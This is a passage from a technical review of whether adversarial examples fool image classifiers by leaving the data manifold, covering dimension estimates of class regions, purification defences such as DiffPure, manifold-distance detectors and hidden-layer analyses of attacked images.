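| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 20 |
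| CLIP, 32-by-32 images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 410 | 22 |
| CLIP, 224-by-224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not measured | not measured |

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension by both estimates. The participation ratio showed the same trend on ImageNet, where the confidence threshold was 0.8.

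CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" consists of images whose similarity to the prompt is at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Real photographs score about 0.3 for such prompts and white noise about 0.25, so the region for "cat" excludes most photographs of cats. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used a prompt made of random letters. Its region had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

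Within a single network, the regions of different classes can differ a lot in dimension. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the participation ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these three regions looked recognisably like the animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. A region can have a low dimension without extending in the same directions as the photographs. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the region overlapped with those of real images only slightly more than expected by chance.

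On average, a noise image had to move a squared L2 distance of about 600 to reach the regions of lowest dimension, and this distance fell towards zero for the regions of highest dimension. For comparison, two random noise images are about 512 apart in squared distance. Photographs of other classes had to move slightly less than noise images, and networks whose regions were far from noise also had regions far from photographs.

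### An ellipsoid in a cube of images

To explain why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point of the cube [0, 1]ᴰ. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2 ,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

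The 6 comes from the cube, where each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. A uniform random number in that range has variance 1/12, so the difference between two independent ones has variance 1/6, and each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between the image and the centre. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, so it is no closer to the image than its centre is. In the other d directions together, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid extends to about R. The second term covers the gap between them, which is zero if the ellipsoid extends far enough.

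Their numerical example uses D = 3,072 and half-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. If d = 10, the squared distance is about 510. If d = 3,072, the first term vanishes and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The exact value is closer to 50, the figure Salvatore and colleagues give. The formula underestimates it because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and a typical image extends beyond the ellipsoid's short axes.

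The model predicts the right direction for the effect but the wrong size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 have an average length of about 0.3. The ellipsoid is also an odd way to represent a region inside the cube, since with these half-axes its volume is more than 10²⁵⁰ times that of the cube.

The model is also hard to reconcile with the behavior of robust networks. At d = 250, the squared distance is 470, only 8% less than at d = 10. If dimension explained vulnerability, the most robust networks would already be nearly as safe as a network whose regions were as small as the classes of photographs. But they misclassify more than a quarter of test images under perturbations with an L2 length of at most 1.7.

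### What the estimates measure

In the ordinary mathematical sense, all these regions have the same dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image gets a probability of 0.95 for "cat", every image close enough to it gets more than 0.9. The region therefore extends some distance around each of its points in all 3,072 dimensions, except where the edge of the cube cuts it off. This holds for both robust and fragile networks, and a robust network's regions may well extend further around each photograph.

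The set of all images that people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a photograph of a cat with faint noise added is still obviously a cat. The participation ratio of 10 describes the much smaller set where photographs of a class tend to fall. In an informal check, adding noise to recognisable images raised both estimates to about 250, close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

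The estimates must therefore depend on how the samples are spread within the region, and the samples began as noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate formula for the participation ratio measured from N samples with D coordinates each:

$$\frac{1}{d_{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

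where γ is the value that unlimited samples and coordinates would give. For independent noise the last term is zero. A million noise images that no network has touched would therefore have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at the size of CIFAR-10 and 130,800 at the size of ImageNet. These are almost exactly the figures for the standard networks.

We would expect this if the ascent barely changes the noise before a standard network becomes confident. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues support this explanation. Samples from standard networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variance in most directions is around 0.1, close to the starting images' variance of 1/12. The figure of 3,060 thus shows that almost every noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat, but it doesn't measure how much of the space the network would classify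 as a cat.

The estimated dimension depends on the starting images as well as the region. In another informal check, the ascent started from images of a single uniform colour. The participation ratio was about 3, compared with thousands when starting from noise, and the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 13. A colour is specified by three numbers, so here too the participation ratio seems to reflect the dimension of the starting set. Starting from noise is still a reasonable choice if the aim is to cover the cube.

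For robust networks, we do learn something about the network from the estimate. The participation ratio is about 3,063 for the starting noise and about 250 for the final images, so the ascent must have pushed very different noise images towards similar patterns. In at least a few classes, these patterns look like the right animal.

The starting point also links the two main findings, because samples that have moved only a short way from it keep the dimension of noise, while those that have moved a long way can lose it. Salvatore and colleagues treat the link between dimension and distance as a confirmed prediction of their theory, but the sampling method would tend to produce such a link anyway.

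### A different estimate with the opposite trend

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated the dimension of class regions without relying on the spread of samples. Two flat surfaces placed at random in a D-dimensional space generally meet once their dimensions add up to D. The researchers therefore took a random flat slice through a training image from another class and searched it for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. If the search begins to succeed reliably when the slice has d* dimensions, the region's effective dimension is D − d*.

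For a well-trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the dimension of each class's region exceeded 3,000, in line with the later result. But the trend across networks was the opposite. The regions had higher dimension in networks that were wider, trained on more images, or more robust to random noise and image corruptions. Two of the researchers, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, also worked on the 2026 paper.

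Both trends can be real. Fort and colleagues measured robustness to noise and corruptions, not attacks, and the networks they compared had standard rather than adversarial training. Their method also measures how wide a region looks from the starting image, so a region counts as high-dimensional if it is large or close. A network that recognises cats through heavy noise needs a large region for "cat". Given both papers, it is hard to say that robust networks generally have low-dimensional classes.

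The estimates for photographs also disagree. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of 260 for a typical CIFAR-10 class, while the 2026 paper reports about 10. The lower figure is more believable, because Fort and colleagues also report that 98 principal directions contain 90% of the variance. By the formula above, the participation ratio can then be at most 98/0.81, or about 121, which is less than the 260 they report.

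### Volume instead of dimension

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But they didn't measure volume, and neither dimension nor volume alone determines how close a region is to a typical image. A ball of radius 0.1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but a typical random image is more than 20 away from it. A flat sheet through the middle of the cube, such as all images with an average brightness of exactly 0.5, has no volume, yet a typical random image is only about 0.3 from it.

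A sufficiently large volume does guarantee closeness, at least for random images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a known property of high-dimensional cubes to show that if a region takes up a share V of the cube, then at most a share e^(−πε²) of the cube is farther from the region than

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}} .$$

Even if a region's share V of the cube is only a millionth, about 96% of all possible images are within a distance of 3.1 of it, whatever its shape. If V is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, about 96% are within 9.6.

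However, photographs could all belong to the remaining 4%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of vegetable seed images in a box aligned with its principal directions. At 32 by 32 pixels, the box for an average class took up about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. The remaining share would be smaller than that only if ε were at least 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. The theorem therefore can't show that photographs are close to every class region.

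Attacks on photographs provide more direct evidence because they don't depend on any estimate of dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared attacks that aim for one chosen class with attacks that accept any wrong answer. The attacks aimed at a chosen class always needed a larger perturbation, but the difference shrank as resolution rose, and in practice an attack could reach any class from any other. This supports the claim that a photograph lies close to every class.

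A related quantity is the size of the decision boundary. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so its "volume" is a surface area. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates this area from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. A layer that extends a small distance ε on either side has a volume of about 2ε times the area.

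1. Draw 100,000 random points close to the training images, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10).
2. Attack each point with a single gradient step of at most 0.003 per pixel.
3. Count the share of points whose label changes, which is proportional to the area of the boundary near the data.

They applied this to small networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units. In convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary's volume near the training data was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. Burfitt and colleagues did not relate boundary volume to robust accuracy. But the share of slightly noisy images whose class a tiny attack can change is itself a measure of fragility. Comparing that share across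 the 18 networks would test the idea of crowded class regions without the problems of the dimension estimates.

### Does high dimension cause fragility?

The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that low dimension causes robustness. Most of the robust networks are robust because of adversarial training, which makes a network's class probabilities change more slowly as the pixels change. That alone would make the ascent from noise longer and the samples more likely to end up with a common pattern, in which case the low dimension would be a result of robustness.

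The choice of threshold also affects the comparison between standard and robust networks. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks often give only 60 to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's regions but not from a standard network's. Multiplying all of a robust network's class scores by ten before converting them to probabilities would leave its predictions and robust accuracy unchanged, but it would raise the network's confidence and enlarge its regions above 0.9. The ascent would probably stop sooner, and the estimated dimension would rise with no change in how easy the network is to fool.

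Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, so deliberate optimisation didn't produce the correlation. But this also means they observed the supposed cause without changing it. When Melamed and colleagues suspected that the starting weights were a cause, they shrank those weights and measured the effect on the attacks. The equivalent experiment here would train a network to have smaller class regions, without showing it attacked images, and then measure its robust accuracy.

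## Returning images to the manifold as a test

If an attacked image fools a classifier because it has left the data manifold, moving it back should restore the correct classification, and the attack should be detectable from the image's distance to the manifold.

The first prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, because exact projection would undo most ordinary attacks, whatever had caused the errors. On FONTS, the projection of an attacked letter was almost always the original letter, which the network had classified correctly. The test is harder if the attacker plans for the projection. Projection discards the normal part of a small perturbation, so only the tangent part can cause errors. Every image that reaches the classifier then lies on the manifold, so any remaining errors are on-manifold errors. On Squiggles, an attack along the manifold left an accuracy of 94.8%, so exact projection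 should achieve about the same accuracy against such an attacker.

Projecting a photograph onto the manifold requires a learned model of natural images. *PurSAMERE* (2026) divides such defences, known as adversarial purification, into methods that project an image onto a learned surface and methods that move it to where natural images are more probable.

### Three purification methods

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) moves images towards higher probability under PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. PixelDefend adjusts an attacked image in the same pixel order.

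1. Compute the probability of each of the 256 possible values for the current pixel and colour channel, given the values already processed.
2. Choose the most probable value within 16 steps of the current one, and write it into the image.
3. After the last pixel, pass the new image to the unchanged classifier.

The 16-step limit keeps the picture's content from changing. Choosing one value at a time doesn't find the most probable image within that limit, but a gradient search did worse and often made the image less probable.

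Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, came closest to a literal projection. They trained a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, on clean images only. For each incoming image x, the defence solves

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

by a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points. The classifier receives G(z\*) and never sees x itself. This removes everything that the generator can't draw, including real details of the picture. Samangouei and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

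DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model. The attacked image xₐ is first mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier receives the result. A larger t\* means a smaller α and more noise. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the object in the picture.

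Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but the bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation. Their theory therefore doesn't guarantee that purification brings an attacked image closer to the clean one.

### Early results and later tests

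The first results looked good. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary ResNet's accuracy to 0%. Song and colleagues raised this to 46% with PixelDefend, and to 70% by combining an adaptive version with adversarial training. DiffPure reached 70.64% under the same budget, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 4/255.

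Many of these defences failed against attackers who knew about them, and *When adversarial examples are excusable* says that defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis have a poor record. Nie and colleagues list PixelDefend at 9% robust accuracy in a stronger test. Liu and Wei cite two re-evaluations in which DiffPure's robust accuracy also fell, to 46.84% and 45.83%, and *NADD* (2026) notes that the original way of testing DiffPure can overstate robust accuracy.

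*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, based on 512 test images. The first two methods in the table used a larger classifier than the others.

| Purification method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| ADBM | 91.90% | 47.70% |
| AMRM-Pure | 92.03% | 50.57% |
| ADDT | 89.94% | 55.76% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% |

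AMRM-Pure uses a model that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. It adjusts the attacked image by gradient steps so that the model reconstructs it better. The fine-tuned version was also the best purifier on the other small-image datasets, with robust accuracy of 55.90% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 29.91% on CIFAR-100.

Dou and colleagues also compare their method with adversarial training under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their best purifier reaches 75.83% accuracy, against 63.35% for the best adversarially trained network. But they acknowledge that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. If we use the 62.13% from the stronger test instead, the two approaches are about equal.

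The fine-tuned AMRM-Pure and ADDT both used a classifier's errors to train the purifier, so the 62.13% reflects more than a model of what natural images look like. When the classifier's errors are not used in training, AMRM-Pure reaches 50.57%.

### What purification removes

Diffusion purifiers draw new random numbers every time they run, which makes them harder to attack whether or not they return images to the manifold. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by testing attackers who knew the random numbers in advance. A purifier that was random only in its noising step lost almost all its robustness to such an attacker, who should have gained little if the noise simply washed out the perturbation. A purifier that was also random while denoising lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew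 the random numbers for both steps.

Liu and Wei found the same on a larger scale. When the attack and the test used the same random numbers, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. A real attacker may not know these numbers, so the higher figures are still relevant to security. The lower figures are better evidence of whether returning an image to the manifold restores the right answer.

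The remaining robustness does have something to do with the manifold. Liu and Wei measured how much a purifier f shrinks a small perturbation η when its random numbers are fixed:

$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{\lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert} .$$

For the purifier with 23.7% robust accuracy, the rate was 0.231, so about a quarter of a random perturbation's length remained. This is compatible with the other finding, that purified images end up farther from the clean original, because the purifier moves all the slightly altered versions of a photograph to nearly the same point, some distance from the photograph itself.

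A simple model shows which perturbations shrink. If the data form a Gaussian cloud with variance σᵢ² along direction i, one denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation in that direction by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2} .$$

With h = 0.009, purification shrinks a perturbation to a tenth of its length in a direction of variance 0.01, but by less than 1% in a direction of variance 1. It therefore removes most of an off-manifold change and keeps nearly all of an on-manifold one, as the off-manifold account requires.

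Across purifiers and noise levels, stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 0.1% at a compression rate of 0.552, 8.6% at 0.299 and 43.0% at 0.177. Liu and Wei also predicted robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand and assumed that purification multiplies the size of the attack by the compression rate. This predicted 26.0% for the purifier that scored 23.7%, and 10.6% for one that scored 10.9%.

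That success only partly supports the manifold explanation. The purifier shrinks mainly off-manifold changes, but the prediction uses only the amount of shrinkage. Any other method that reduced the perturbation by the same factor without spoiling the image should help as much.

### Detecting an attack by its distance

Detecting that an image is unusual is easier than repairing it. Jha, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, estimated a low-dimensional manifold from the training images and used an image's distance from it to decide whether the image was adversarial. The method needs no labels, attack examples or changes to the classifier. Adversarial examples were farther from the manifold than ordinary images. The distance increased with the attack's confidence (how strongly it makes the classifier prefer the wrong class), so the attacks most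 likely to succeed were the easiest to detect.

However, a more confident attack generally needs a longer perturbation, which moves the image farther from the manifold, just as harmless noise of the same length would. The trend Jha and colleagues found would therefore appear even if distance from the manifold did not contribute to the error.

Song and colleagues' detector, which uses probability instead of distance, shows this problem clearly. It counts how many of the N training images are no more probable than the new image under PixelCNN. If the count is T, the p-value is

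$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1} .$$

An image less probable than all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gets a p-value of about 0.00002. The detector worked especially well on images with random noise of up to 8 steps per pixel, but an ordinary ResNet still classified 87% of those correctly. It worked less well on two attacks that search for very small perturbations, even though those attacks reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 6% and 0%. Low probability is a sign that someone has altered an image, but a poor guide to whether the classifier will mislabel it. Song and colleagues suggest that random noise reduces accuracy less because of a bias that many networks share.

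Detectors can also read a network's hidden layers instead of the pixels, where distances may relate more closely to the classifier's decision.

### Reducing the classifier's sensitivity off the manifold

Instead of repairing images, one can train a classifier to ignore off-manifold changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, call it gradient leaking when most of a classifier's gradient points in normal directions. They used the top d principal directions of the training images to approximate the tangent directions. The share of the gradient g that does not leak is then

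$$\alpha_d = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (g \cdot v_i)^2}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2},$$

where vᵢ is the i-th principal direction.

On CIFAR-10, the top 300 directions hold 96.85% of the images' variance but only 4.0% of the gradient's squared length in an ordinary DenseNet, a common image network. A random vector would have 9.8% there, so the gradient has a smaller share in the directions where images vary most than chance would predict. For the top 800 directions, the figure is 27.3%, close to the 26% expected by chance. On ImageNet, the gradient's share in the top directions is larger than chance would predict. Four ordinary networks had only 1.1% to 2.1% of the gradient in the top 400 directions, but a random vector would have less than 0.3%.

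Li and colleagues tried to stop the leaking by altering the training images.

1. Find the principal directions of the training set.
2. Remove everything outside the top d directions from each image, so that small variations there can no longer help the network to guess the class.
3. Add random noise in the next ten directions, with ten times the spread the data originally had there, so that relying on them leads to mistakes.
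4. Train the network on these images, then test it on unaltered ones.

The table gives their results for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average L2 length of the smallest successful perturbation they found. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Training | Test error | Gradient in top 300 directions | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 0.090 |
| Top 800 directions | 6.97% | 24.4% | 0.160 |
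| Top 800 directions plus noise | 8.82% | 46.0% | 0.208 |
| Top 300 directions | 11.71% | 71.3% | 0.256 |
| Top 300 directions plus noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 41.6% | 0.664 |

Every reduction in leaking made the network harder to fool. Changing the supposed cause had the predicted effect, as it did when Melamed and colleagues used smaller starting weights. The direction of the gradient also seems to matter separately from its size. Adding noise to the version with 800 directions made the gradient slightly larger, which should have made attacks easier, but the perturbations had to be 30% larger to fool the network.

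But the last two rows show that leaking can't fully explain the vulnerability. With 300 directions plus noise, only 6% of the squared gradient still leaks, but perturbations averaging 0.308 in length still fool the network. A network trained with TRADES leaks far more, yet withstands perturbations twice as large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address on-manifold robustness and that principal directions only roughly approximate the manifold.

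They also combined the method with a different training loss and tested it with PGD at 8/255. With 50 attack steps, restricting the images to 300 directions raised robust accuracy from 9.2% to 29.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 87.9%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 48.9% robust accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy. The 29.2% may still overstate robustness, since the same network had scored 43.9% against a 10-step attack. The adversarially trained network lost less than two points under the longer attack.

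### An inaccurate manifold or an incomplete account

Defenders of the off-manifold account can blame the generative models when purification fails. Nie and colleagues report that this was the usual explanation for the weakness of earlier purifiers, whose models missed some kinds of image or generated poor ones.

The measurements support this to some extent. If a class of CIFAR-10 images has about 20 dimensions, exact projection would reduce a random perturbation to 8% of its length. Liu and Wei's purifier left 23%, which is what exact projection onto a surface of about 160 dimensions would leave. An attacker may also be able to mislead the purifier, since learned models can be fragile. Dou and colleagues found that invisible perturbations badly disrupted their model's reconstructions of hidden patches.

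Results for faces suggest that a learned manifold can also be too permissive. A model flexible enough to reproduce every detail of a face may also reproduce much of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues used several generative models to process images before a network checked them for eyeglasses. The three models that kept accuracy on clean images above 97% had accuracies between 0% and 26.37% under attack. With an encoder-based generator and DiffPure, clean accuracy was only about 94%, but accuracy under attack was 75% and about 90%, respectively.

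The other possibility is that the off-manifold account is incomplete, and classifiers also make many mistakes on images that have returned to the manifold. Liu and Wei used a standard metric to measure how similar collections of purified images were to a clean collection. The more similar collections weren't consistently more robust, although a better approximation to the manifold ought to help. This is only mild evidence against the off-manifold account, because two collections can be similar overall even if many individual images are slightly off the manifold.

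Estimates of how well exact projection would work on photographs depend heavily on the manifold's assumed dimension. In the dimpled-manifold experiments, which used 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10, attacks restricted to tangent directions needed an average length of about 1.9. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 can be no longer than 1.74, so exact projection onto that manifold should protect many of the images. But when Xiao and colleagues allowed attacks in the top 500 principal directions, accuracy fell to 12%. If natural images filled those directions, projection would give little protection.

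An experiment on Squiggles could separate the two explanations by comparing exact projection with a diffusion purifier trained on the images alone, using the same classifier and an attacker who knows everything about both methods. The program that draws the curves can compute the projection, and the search can start from each curve's true latent code to avoid local minima. If accuracy stayed near 95% with exact projection but fell far below that with the learned purifier, the learned manifold would be the cause. If accuracy fell sharply with both, the latent attack must have missed many on-manifold errors, and the off-manifold account would be incomplete even where the manifold is known.

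The first outcome seems more likely on Squiggles, because the latent attack found so few errors, but that wouldn't settle the question for photographs. To test photographs, one could collect the purified images that still fool a classifier and check whether people, or a separately trained detector, can tell them from untouched photographs of the same class. If they can't, the classifier is making its mistakes on the manifold, and a better purifier won't correct them.

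## Adversarial images in the hidden layers

An attack with a budget of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 photograph at most 1.74 in L2 norm, while two different photographs are typically about 20 apart. The network still puts the attacked photograph in another class, so its layers must magnify the difference. Each layer maps the data manifold to a new set of points, so researchers can follow an adversarial example through the network and measure whether it moves off the mapped manifold or towards the wrong class.

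### What can be compared between layers

Raw distances in different layers aren't comparable, partly because layers differ in width. If every coordinate changes by 0.1, the distance is 1.1 in a layer of 128 units but 5.5 in an input of 3,072 pixel values. Layers also differ in scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes all distances in the first of these layers ten times larger without changing any prediction.

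Some quantities don't depend on a layer's overall scale, such as the ratio of two distances within it, the angle between two activation vectors (the lists of a layer's outputs), or the share of an image's nearest neighbours in a given class. Researchers can use these or translate a position in the hidden layer back into pixel space and measure distances there.

Even these quantities are somewhat arbitrary, because multiplying a single ReLU unit's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten can change which images are nearest neighbours without changing any prediction.

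### Following attacked images towards the wrong class

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, asked whether attacked images drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one, jump suddenly, or stay in place until the last layer misjudges them. They trained three networks:

- a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 units (98.0% accuracy)
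- a network for MNIST with two convolutional layers of 16 filters each (98.9%)
- a deeper convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a final hidden layer of 256 units (87.2%).

They attacked each network in four ways and collected about 12,000 adversarial examples per attack. Each attack limits a different norm, such as L0, which counts the changed pixels, or L1, which sums the absolute changes. Their own L0 attack picks the pixel with the steepest gradient, tries different values for it, and repeats this with more pixels until the label changes or it has altered 50 pixels. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations.

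| Attack | Norm it limits | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | L0 | 2.69 | 2.86 | 2.19 |
| Elastic-net (EAD) | L1 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 0.29 |
| Carlini and Wagner (CW) | L2 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| PGD | L∞ | 2.21 | 2.35 | 1.46 |

Their first measure counts neighbours. For each attacked four that the network labels as a nine, they find the k training digits with the nearest activations in each layer, considering only fours and nines. If k_o of these are fours, the ratio k_o/k shows which class the attacked digit is closer to, and it has the same meaning in every layer.

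In the first layers, most neighbours belonged to the correct class under every attack. In later layers, the neighbours changed most under PGD. Almost all neighbours of PGD images came from the wrong class after several layers in the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, but only at the end in the convolutional MNIST network. L0 images ended up with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class. Many L1 and L2 images still had more neighbours from the correct class near the last hidden layer, although the network misclassified them.

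The second measure estimates distances to the two class manifolds in pixel space.

1. Find the k training images of any class whose activations are nearest to those of the attacked image.
2. Find the weighted average of these activations that is closest to the attacked image's activation. The weights αᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the average lies in the convex hull of the neighbours, the smallest convex shape that contains them.
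3. Blend the corresponding training images in pixel space with the same weights.
4. Measure the distance from this blended image to the convex hull of its nearest neighbours in the correct class, and then do the same for the wrong class.

The results agreed with the neighbour counts. In almost all cases, the distance to the wrong class shrank from layer to layer, and PGD had the largest effect. The change was gradual in the fully connected network but happened mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks.

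Both methods show which class an attacked image is closer to, but not how far it is from the data manifold as a whole. The second method estimates an activation's projection by finding the closest point in the hull of its neighbours, but keeps only the weights and discards the distance. An activation far from all the training data would therefore get the same score as its projection. Blending is also a problem because the average of several photographs usually isn't a natural image.

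The attacks differ in their stopping rules as well as their norms. The L0 attack stops as soon as the label changes, and the CW attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so both tend to end just past the decision boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget, and on CIFAR-10 its perturbations were seven times as long as those of the CW attack. Length can't be the only reason for PGD's larger effect, because on MNIST the L0 perturbations were longer than PGD's. But PGD images may be closer to the wrong class because the network is more confident about them. Running PGD with the smallest budget that still changes the label would help to separate the effect of the norm from that of the stopping rule.

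The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (Bečková, 2024) sets out the projection algorithm in full and adds tests of how classes separate in clean data. It doesn't explain why some images get the wrong label even though they are still closer to the correct class in the last hidden layer. One possible reason is that the output layer compares weighted sums of the activations rather than counting neighbours. Suppose that along some direction the fours lie between −2 and −0.5, the nines lie around 5, and the boundary is at 0. The network labels an attacked four at 0.1 a nine, although all its nearest neighbours are fours.

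Bečková concludes that attacks in different norms may cause errors in different ways, so a defence against one type may not work against another. She suggests repeating the measurements on adversarially trained networks and with on-manifold adversarial examples.

### Do attacked images mix with ordinary ones?

Pócoš and colleagues also measured whether attacked images form a separate group in each layer. They used the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how entangled two or more groups of points are. For b points xᵢ with group labels yᵢ, it is

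$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/T}} .$$

Suppose each point picks a neighbour at random and is more likely to pick a closer one. The fraction is the probability that point i picks a member of its own group. If the groups are far apart, this probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the probability is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

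The temperature T sets how quickly the chance of picking a neighbour falls with distance. Pócoš and colleagues chose the T that minimises the loss in each case, so the result doesn't depend on a layer's overall scale. If all distances double, the chosen T quadruples and the loss stays the same.

Here the groups were attacked images and ordinary test images. In both MNIST networks the two were highly entangled and separated only slightly towards the last layers, though PGD images separated sooner than those from the other attacks. Optimising T was too unstable to use on the CIFAR-10 network, but two-dimensional maps of its activations also showed attacked images mixed with test images.

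For comparison, the researchers made images of noise that the networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence. They chose the starting pixels uniformly at random or drew each one from the values that occur at that position in the training images, and then used PGD to reach the required confidence. These images stayed almost completely separate from the test images until the last layer. In the maps, they split into ten clusters towards the end, one per class. A network can therefore be confident about activations that are nowhere near those of natural images, as Salvatore and colleagues' samples from class regions also suggest. (The maps show the uniform noise farther from the real data than the other kind, but Bečková reports that it was more entangled with the real data by the loss.)

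Adversarial examples can be entangled with test images and still lie off the manifold. Suppose a digit's nearest neighbours are 6 away, and an attack moves the digit a distance of 2 at a right angle to the manifold. By Pythagoras, the neighbours are now √(36 + 4) ≈ 6.3 away. The digit is clearly off the manifold, but it has almost the same neighbours at almost the same distances. The noise images separate easily because they started far from any digit, so they aren't a control for small perturbations.

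### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used a measure that can in principle detect a small step off the surface. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within r of the image x. The local intrinsic dimensionality at distance r is

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

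As in the two-nearest-neighbours estimate, F(r) grows like rᵐ on an m-dimensional surface with evenly spread data, so the formula gives m. To estimate it from samples, Ma and colleagues used the distances r₁, …, r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1} .$$

If the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, the estimate is high because the logarithms are close to zero. The estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so the scale of the layer cancels out.

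Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial examples because a perturbation can use every dimension of the input, and because an attacked image's neighbours probably come from more than one class manifold. Simple geometry gives another reason. If x is at a height h above a flat m-dimensional surface, the share of data within r grows like (r² − h²)^{m/2}, and the definition gives

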